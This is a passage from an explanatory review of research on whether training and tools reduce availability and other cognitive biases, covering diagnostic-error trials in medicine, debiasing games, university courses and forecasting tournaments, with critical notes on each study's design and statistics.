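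This trial had no group that only took a second look, so extra time might explain the improvement. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* raises the same doubt about another of Mamede's experiments. A 2015 study led by Sandra Monteiro suggests that a second look alone does little. Residents diagnosed cases quickly and could then review them. They had made errors in half the cases, but changed their diagnosis in only 8 percent of those.

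That result also bears on an objection that two doctors, Steven Pauker and John Wong, made to the 2010 trial. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), they pointed out that reflection takes time, so doctors can use it only selectively. The trial did not show how a doctor would know which cases need it. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes an experiment on dengue fever in which reflection did not always correct the misdiagnoses that availability had caused.

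### Learning what tells diseases apart

If doctors cannot tell when they are being misled, preparing them in advance would help. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tried this in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, with 91 second-year residents from eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. They taught the residents which findings separate diseases that look alike, rather than teaching them about bias.

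The researchers randomly assigned each resident to practise on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For each written case, residents made a diagnosis and then compared it with the alternatives. They listed the findings for and against each disease, and the expected findings that were absent. They picked out the "discriminating features", which are strongly associated with only one of the diseases. Afterwards they checked their answers against tables that four specialists had filled in. The exercise took two hours.

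A week later, the residents rated suggested diagnoses for a few cases, one of which was either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. They then diagnosed six new cases, three resembling bowel disease and three resembling hepatitis, but all with other causes. The earlier example might therefore distort each resident's diagnoses of three cases but should not affect the other three.

The table shows average accuracy, from 0 to 1, according to whether the residents had practised on diseases of that type.

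| | Had practised on these diseases | Had not practised on them |
|---|---|---|
| Similar case shown just before | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| No similar case shown | 0.41 | 0.36 |

A misleading example lowered accuracy by 0.12 among residents who had not practised on those diseases, but by only 0.01 among those who had. Residents without the practice also gave the misleading diagnosis twice as often as those with it. Mamede and colleagues concluded that the practice had made residents less susceptible to availability bias.

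The trial is stronger evidence that the exercise improved diagnosis than that it protected against availability in particular. With that kind of protection, the exercise should have helped more after a misleading example than without one. The improvement was 0.16 after a misleading example and 0.05 without one, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

The published analysis makes this hard to see because it counts residents as "immunised" if they had practised on the same type of disease as the misleading example. On cases where no similar example had appeared, those residents therefore lacked relevant practice. So the test of special protection is the comparison between the two groups' overall averages, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The significant result (p = 0.02) shows that practice improved accuracy on the practised diseases, from about 0.30 to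 0.41 on average.

The distinction may not matter much to patients, since a better diagnosis is welcome whatever the reason. The amount of practice required matters more. Two hours covered one group of look-alike diseases, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts longer than a week. Mamede and colleagues expect that doctors would need repeated practice, as with vaccines that require several doses.

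A second study supports the idea that knowing these features helps. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) tested 62 Dutch residents on cases with misleading examples. The residents then had up to two seconds per question to say whether a particular finding went with a particular disease. On the four cases that an earlier example might distort, the half who knew the discriminating features better gave the misleading diagnosis 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 for the other half. Both halves took about 80 seconds per case, so longer thinking does not explain the difference. But the researchers measured this knowledge instead of assigning it, so the two halves may have differed in other ways, such as general ability.

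The planted examples often had little effect. Overall, those 62 residents gave the misleading diagnosis only slightly more often after seeing it than otherwise (0.66 against 0.56 times out of 4). *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) used much the same method on 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States and found no significant availability effect. A remedy cannot show much benefit when there is little error to remove. The effect may be larger in practice, because a written case supplies all the relevant findings, while a doctor with the wrong disease in mind may never look for them.

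### Biased thinking or missing knowledge?

The emergency physician Patrick Croskerry is the best-known advocate of teaching doctors about their biases. The argument starts from studies of malpractice claims and patients' files, in which investigators found faulty reasoning in about three quarters of the errors. Doctors must first learn how bias affects them, because otherwise they have no reason to guard against it. They can then learn "cognitive forcing strategies", which involve recognising a situation that invites a particular bias and deliberately acting to counter it. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, also stress the setting in which doctors make decisions and want medical students to learn critical thinking.

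Geoffrey Norman of McMaster University and several colleagues think this approach is mistaken. In *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024), they attribute most errors to problems with knowledge rather than reasoning. Experienced doctors are good at diagnosis largely because the right disease comes to mind quickly. On this view, availability is part of expertise, and training should improve what comes to mind.

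One way to reduce availability errors is to mix different diseases during practice so that students learn to distinguish them. Pelaccia and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who learned to read heart tracings this way were about 50 percent more accurate on new ones.

*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in which 145 medical students attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases, including availability, and practised countering them. Another 46 students were given the time for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups took a computer-based exam. In each group, students correctly identified the uncommon disease in 45 percent of their answers to the availability cases.

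This result is evidence against short courses of this kind, but the trial has weaknesses. The original researchers trained the first eight classes and used the next three as controls, although Pelaccia and colleagues write that the students were randomised. The original researchers also calculated that the trial could reliably detect only improvements of about 20 percentage points or more.

It is also unclear whether the cases tested availability. The researchers did not first give students a misleading example. One case was a lung abscess, which students might mistake for pneumonia, and another was pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart that can resemble a heart attack. A student who chose the more common disease might have been swayed by how easily it came to mind, but might equally have been using its true frequency, or might never have learned to recognise the rarer one.

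*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), a reply to Norman's side, argues that doctors' reasoning is hard to assess because it usually happens fast and they rarely write it down. Both sides therefore have trouble finding out what caused an error. In a study of 100 diagnostic errors that Mamede and colleagues cite, reviewers attributed only about 3 percent to missing knowledge. This seems to favour Croskerry, but reviewers of an error know that the diagnosis was wrong. Pelaccia and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of a society for improving diagnosis looked for biases in written cases. They agreed no more than chance would predict, and they found twice as many biases when the last sentence showed the diagnosis to be wrong, which is a clear case of hindsight bias.

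Both explanations could also be true of the same error. A doctor who has recently seen a case of bowel disease and mistakes coeliac disease for it has thought of the wrong disease too readily, and has also missed the findings that would have ruled it out. In trials so far, teaching about diseases has prevented more errors than teaching about biases, but the main trials of the two approaches used different people and different cases. A better test would randomly assign doctors to learn about biases or to spend the same time comparing diseases.

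Recent publications still disagree about how much bias contributes to diagnostic errors and whether training reduces them. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for emergency doctors, calls the research mixed but thinks it tends to show a benefit from bias training. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) blames errors largely on bias and cites a study in which final-year students who had learned about biases diagnosed cases better than a control group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) concludes that bias and missing knowledge contribute to errors to a similar degree, and that interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent benefits.

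### What the reviews found

Part of this disagreement comes from how reviewers count successes. Ludolph and Schulz (2018), in *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making*, found 87 studies of attempts to reduce biases in health decisions, of which 60 were at least partly successful. This is encouraging about debiasing in general, but it is weak evidence on whether a doctor can avoid an availability error, because the review covers many biases, includes the judgments of patients and the public as well as doctors, and counts even partial success.

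Tung and Melchiorre (2022), in *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis*, looked only at diagnosis. Of the 17 studies they found, 8 reported better accuracy, 5 reported no improvement, and 4 measured something else, such as knowledge of biases. The successes do not seem to come from poor research, since 5 of the 7 studies they rated as good were successful, compared with 1 of the 4 they rated as poor.

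Tung and Melchiorre report in their review that 6 of 8 interventions that taught people about biases succeeded. This supports Croskerry less strongly than it appears to, because the eight include the Brazilian trial, in which residents learned about diseases. Tung and Melchiorre reasoned that the trial had raised awareness of availability indirectly, but Mamede and colleagues designed it as an alternative to teaching about biases.

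None of the 17 studies tested whether doctors made better diagnoses of real patients, and none followed people for long. Only 30 of the 1,530 participants were fully trained senior doctors. Senior doctors may have less to gain from lessons about diseases because they already know more of the features that distinguish one disease from another.

### Replacing recall

Another approach is to give people accurate information so they don't have to rely on memory. In 2017, for example, drowning killed 3,709 Americans and fires killed 2,812. Someone who thinks fires kill more can correct the error by looking up the numbers, without any training.

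A count is less prone to availability errors than memory because one new case hardly changes it. Suppose that 4 of the last 200 patients who came to an emergency department with certain symptoms had a blood clot in the lungs, which is 2 percent. If the next patient has a clot, the figure rises to 5 in 201, or about 2.5 percent. A doctor judging from memory might feel that the risk had risen much more, and displaying the department's figures could correct that impression.

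This recommendation is sensible but has had little direct testing. Tung and Melchiorre sorted the interventions in their review into teaching about biases, teaching strategies and using tools. The tools were all checklists. Outside medicine, printing the failure rate of new businesses on an investment offer is also only a suggestion.

People probably also need to see statistics when they make the decision. The rise in insurance in New York's flood zone after Hurricane Sandy faded despite the documents that home buyers there receive.

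Base rates help when a rare disease comes to mind too easily, as after a striking case, but they can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In Sherbino's exam, the correct answers were the uncommon diseases, so telling students how common each disease was would have made the wrong answers seem more likely.

A list of possible diagnoses reminds a doctor of diseases that did not come to mind. The doctor can recognize a diagnosis on the list instead of having to recall it, just as a master list of objectives helped business students see what they had left out. Other checklists include questions about the doctor's thinking, such as whether they have considered the flaws of heuristics.

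In one experiment, a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy significantly, while a checklist of debiasing questions did not. This fits the view that doctors need knowledge more than warnings. But in a later study of heart tracings, neither a debiasing checklist nor one about the content of the tracings helped. The cases may have been too easy, since even the novices did well on them.

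In Tung and Melchiorre's review, 4 of the 6 studies that used checklists reported better accuracy. These were mostly tests on written cases, where the researcher hands the checklist to the participant. Only one study looked at how doctors used a checklist in a clinic. The doctors said they liked it, but they seldom used it.

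## Does general training against biases last and carry over?

A remedy for one bias helps only people who know they are facing that bias. Schools, universities and intelligence agencies have therefore tried to teach people to resist many biases, hoping they will use the skill wherever they need it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of such teaching, with 10,941 students.

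Trained students gave fewer biased answers than untrained ones, with an average effect size of g = 0.26. The average trained student therefore did better than about 60 percent of untrained students.

The margin of error runs from 0.14 to 0.39, so the average trained student did better than an estimated 56 to 65 percent of untrained students. This range allows for chance but not for faults in the trials, and Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having a high or unclear risk of bias. In this technical sense, a trial is at risk if, for example, many students drop out of one group or the markers know who received the training. The risk is unclear if the researchers did not report such details. There were also signs of publication bias, so the true average may well be lower than 0.26.

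*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal article by two of the reviewers, reports that educational games worked better than lectures and that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one. Training with good feedback worked well against overconfidence, but confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, hardly changed. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the trials of games and lectures probably differed in other ways too. In announcing the review, the University of Queensland (2025) said that feedback helps because people tend to remember only the times they were right. The students who misremembered their predictions about Nixon's trips had much the same problem.

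### One game, two months later

The finding about confirmation bias is surprising because a computer game had seemed to reduce it considerably. Morewedge and colleagues compared two hour-long games with half-hour videos about the same biases. An American intelligence research agency funded the work and chose six biases that it thought affected analysts. Neither availability nor hindsight bias was among them. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error. The second covered anchoring, errors caused by representativeness, and social projection, which is assuming that other people think and feel as one does.

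In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes judgments prone to the three biases. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased their own judgments were and practises on new problems. The videos gave definitions, examples and advice but no feedback. Everyone took a test before the training, another straight after it, and a third online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

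The table shows how far people's average bias scores fell below their scores on the first test.

| Experiment | Training | Straight after | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Game | 46% | 35% |
| First | Video | 19% | 20% |
| Second | Game | 32% | 24% |
| Second | Video | 26% | 19% |

Most of the improvement remained after two or three months. At the last test, the game was clearly better than the video in the first experiment, but its advantage in the second fell just short of statistical significance. Personal feedback may explain the game's advantage, but people who played it also trained for twice as long.

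Video viewers learned more than players about the biases themselves. Right after training in the first experiment, viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising the three biases and telling them apart, and players scored 59. People can evidently learn what a bias is without learning to avoid it, as Kenyon and Beaulac argued.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe a later study in which some people watched a video unrelated to biases. They were less biased eight weeks later than straight afterwards, apparently because they had practised on the tests. The games reduced bias more than the unrelated video did, so practice probably accounts for only part of the gains in the table. In that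 study's first experiment, four of five games also reduced bias more than a video about biases after eight weeks, but in its second, no game did after twelve weeks.

### Near and far transfer

Transfer means applying a trained skill to tasks or settings different from those used in training. Psychologists call it near when the new task closely resembles the practice problems and far when it does not. In one puzzle in the game, a cake turned out well, perhaps because the baker used honey. The right test is to bake it again without the honey and change nothing else. Solving the same kind of puzzle about a garden fertiliser would be near transfer. A manager would show far transfer by seeing sales rise after an advertising campaign and thinking to check sales in a town that had no campaign.

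To use the lesson, the manager has to notice that the situation calls for it, remember the method and work out how to apply it. People who take a test that resembles the training can skip the first step, because the questions remind them of the lesson. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people can solve such problems before a course and 60 can afterwards, a gain of 40 on the test. If only a quarter of the people who gained the skill would notice that a real decision calls for it, the gain in daily life is 10.

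Skill in judgment can be narrow. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters were well calibrated about rain but overconfident about their answers to general knowledge questions.

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that had measured bias at least two weeks after training or had tested far transfer. They counted transfer as far only if researchers measured people's behaviour without their knowledge, in a realistic setting that differed from the training. Of 52 articles, 12 had measured lasting effects well enough, and only one of these had also tested far transfer. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions.

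Morewedge and colleagues had tested a nearer kind of transfer. They measured confirmation bias with six kinds of puzzle, three of which the game taught. Players also improved on the other three, and two months later they still did better on them than before they played. This is encouraging, but the study had no untrained group, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the game.

### A test that students did not recognise

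The one study of far transfer that Korteling and colleagues found, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), used the first of these games. The participants were graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered all of them free training in managerial decisions, on dates they chose from a 20-day period. During the same weeks, they solved a business case in one of their ordinary classes. Some had already played the game by then and others had not. Different staff ran the class and the training, and nobody told the students that the two were connected.

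The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launching in cold weather in 1986. The student runs a motor racing team and must decide whether to race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a smaller but certain cost. The story and the possible winnings favour racing. A graph of the temperatures at which engines have failed shows no clear pattern by itself. Only a student who compares it with a second graph, of races without failures, will see that an engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

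Of the 182 trained students, 58.8 percent made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 untrained students. The gap is 13 points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 24, or one fewer bad decision for every seven or eight students trained. The accepted manuscript of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describes trained students as 29 percent less likely to race, but the published version gives 19 percent, which matches the raw figures.

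The main weakness is that the students chose when to train, so those who signed up early may have been more careful to begin with. Trained students scored slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer, perhaps because more reflective students trained first or because the training made students more reflective.

Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores, and for grades and work experience, and the difference remained. They also compared only students who had trained within a few days before or after the case, who should be more alike. If the effect came from differences between early and late volunteers, it should have shrunk in this comparison, but it grew. Among students whose training fell within a day of the case, half of those already trained chose to race, compared with 12 of the 14 not yet trained. These checks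 make selection a less likely explanation, but the last one depends on very few people.

It is less clear whether the effect lasted. Among 57 students who had trained at least six weeks before the case, 63 percent chose to race. That is 9 points below the untrained students, but the margin of error is about 15 points.

Korteling and colleagues suspected that the students had learned a limited "trick" of looking for evidence against a hypothesis they were testing. The case did not separately test how people interpret and remember evidence, which are also part of confirmation bias. But the case looked nothing like the puzzles in the game, and a trick that people apply unprompted to a new kind of problem is worth teaching. Korteling and colleagues also write that only about 19 percent of the students showed transfer, but they misread the figure, which is the relative fall in the number of bad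 decisions.

The case was very different from the training, but it was also quite different from a real decision. It was a class exercise about an imaginary team, and a wrong answer had no consequences.

### A whole term

An hour of training may be too little to teach people to notice when a rule applies. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied a university course that spent most of a term on this skill. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case that students readily agreed with, such as someone who eats chocolate one day, gets acne the next and blames the chocolate. Students learned each rule as a rhyme, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls". For the rest of the term they worked on harder problems in mixed order, so they had to work out which rule applied to each one. When they missed one, the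 teacher reminded them of the easy case.

Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students on this course with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes. The test had one question for each error. Students read some facts and a conclusion, such as that crime fell by 3 percent after a new law, so the law had reduced crime. They rated how strong a reason the facts gave for the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong). Since the facts gave little or no support, lower ratings were better.

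The table shows the average ratings of the 28 trained and 66 untrained students who took all three tests.

| Error | Trained: start of term | End of term | 16 months later | Untrained: start of term | End of term | 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Ignoring that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
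| Continuing with something because of money or effort already spent | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Forgetting to compare an option with its alternatives | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

After 16 months, the two groups' ratings differed by a d of about 0.6 to 1.5, several times the average in the review by Swaryandini and colleagues. The course did not reduce a fifth error, the gambler's fallacy (expecting a run of luck to even out), but students had hardly made that error before the term began.

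The trained students still accepted two sound arguments in the same test, though slightly less readily than the other students did, so they had not just learned to reject everything.

However, students chose their own courses, and only 94 of the original 397 took the last test. Its questions were new but had the same format as the earlier ones and came from the same researchers, one of whom had taught the course. Former students who saw a "statement of facts" followed by a conclusion probably remembered what to do with it. The results show that people can remember a rule for more than a year, but not that they notice when to use it outside such a test.

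### Short videos and younger pupils

A term-long course is expensive, so other researchers have tried much shorter lessons. Stoycheff, Baruh and Cemalcılar (2026), in *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention*, showed 1,038 university teachers and students a scene that invited one of 21 biases. A randomly assigned half also saw an extra segment that put the scene in a different light. The segment reduced biased decisions much more among teachers (d = 0.51) than among students (d = 0.11). With a d of 0.11, the average student who saw the segment did better than only about 54 percent of those who did not. Students benefited only when they had subtitles in their native language.

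The main result is hard to interpret because the extra segment gave people new information about the scene. Someone who changes their mind after learning more may have reasoned well both times. Teachers who had seen the segment were also less biased on later, unrelated tasks, which is better evidence of debiasing, but students who had seen it were not.

Younger pupils may learn some of the same lessons. For *Overcoming cognitive biases to develop students' critical thinking skills*, Mayenson Bremnes, Betrancourt and Sander (2026) taught 92 fifth-graders for 12 weeks about confirmation bias, mistaking correlation for causation, and trusting a claim because of who makes it. The children improved on 14 of 16 tests. They became better at choosing trustworthy sources and more often used several. But the abstract mentions no comparison class, so growing older, ordinary lessons and familiarity with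 the tests may explain some of the improvement.

### Analysts and forecasters

General training might be most useful to people whose job is to judge risks. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained more than half of the experts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for one European government. They point out that availability could lead such analysts to overrate disasters that are easy to remember, but they measured only confirmation bias and the bias blind spot.

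The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture and a group exercise on the motor racing case. The 56 analysts who took both tests showed less confirmation bias than 116 master's students, even on questions unrelated to their work. Both groups improved by a similar amount, and neither lost the bias altogether. But everyone took the second test straight after the lesson, and there was no untrained group. The study is good evidence that experts can learn from such a lesson, but it cannot show whether their later risk assessments improved.

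Forecasting tournaments are a harder test because people must predict real events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a tournament in which volunteers spent four years answering questions that mattered to American intelligence agencies, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to less than an hour of training on common biases and on practical methods, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Starting from past frequency replaces recall with a count, which seems to be the most promising remedy for availability errors.

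Trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones, measured by the Brier score. This score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the event happens and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it does not, so someone whose 70 percent forecasts come true 70 percent of the time averages 0.42. Cutting that by 10 percent gives 0.38, about the average for someone whose 75 percent forecasts come true 75 percent of the time.

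This is some of the best evidence that a short course can improve judgments about real events, and the benefit appeared in each year's tournament. The benefit is not far transfer as Korteling and colleagues define it, because the forecasters knew researchers were scoring them and had learned methods meant for this task. Chang and colleagues counted only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so we can conclude little from the results about those who lost interest.

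Other results for forecasters vary. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), researchers gave some people about 30 minutes of training, while a control group read popular articles about forecasting that contained no advice. The two groups had been equally accurate beforehand, but the trained group was more accurate afterwards (d = 0.56). Animated lessons worked better than static ones.

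*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones in the tournaments that Chang and colleagues had studied. Trained forecasters wrote longer explanations and used more of the reasoning that the course had taught, but they were not reliably more accurate. With groups of this size, the analysis had only about a 50% chance of detecting a small benefit (d = 0.2), though it would almost certainly have detected one as large as 0.56.

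### Courses that mention availability or hindsight

Few researchers have tested whether general training reduces the two biases. The studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed covered 14 biases, but not availability or hindsight bias. The closest was outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* reports a trial in which 50 Hungarian students learned about outcome bias and five other errors in a three-hour session. According to Korteling and colleagues, the students had not reliably improved on any single bias four weeks later, only on a combined score for four statistical errors that did not include outcome bias. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

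Courses teach about availability more often than studies test that teaching. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* found that courses for health workers covered availability more often than any other cognitive bias, always in a single session. One of those courses was the seminar that did not help medical students in Sherbino's trial.

*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a brief online lesson about availability and two other errors. People answered one question on each, learned the correct answers and wrote down what the lesson had taught them. They then did better on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, but a higher score does not show that they had become better at judging how common something is.

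Even the most successful general courses may not help much with these two biases. Bishop and colleagues chose errors that arise when people use a poor rule, because teachers can replace it with a better one. MacCoun thinks hindsight bias is not that kind of error, and availability may not be either. Korteling and colleagues argue that the brain cannot erase information it has taken in, so an outcome will always influence later judgments to some extent. This may be too pessimistic, since discrediting an answer can make hindsight bias disappear.

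Forecasting tournaments would be a good place to test whether training reduces hindsight bias, because they keep a dated record of every prediction. After the events, researchers could ask trained and untrained forecasters to recall the probabilities they had given, and compare their answers with the record.
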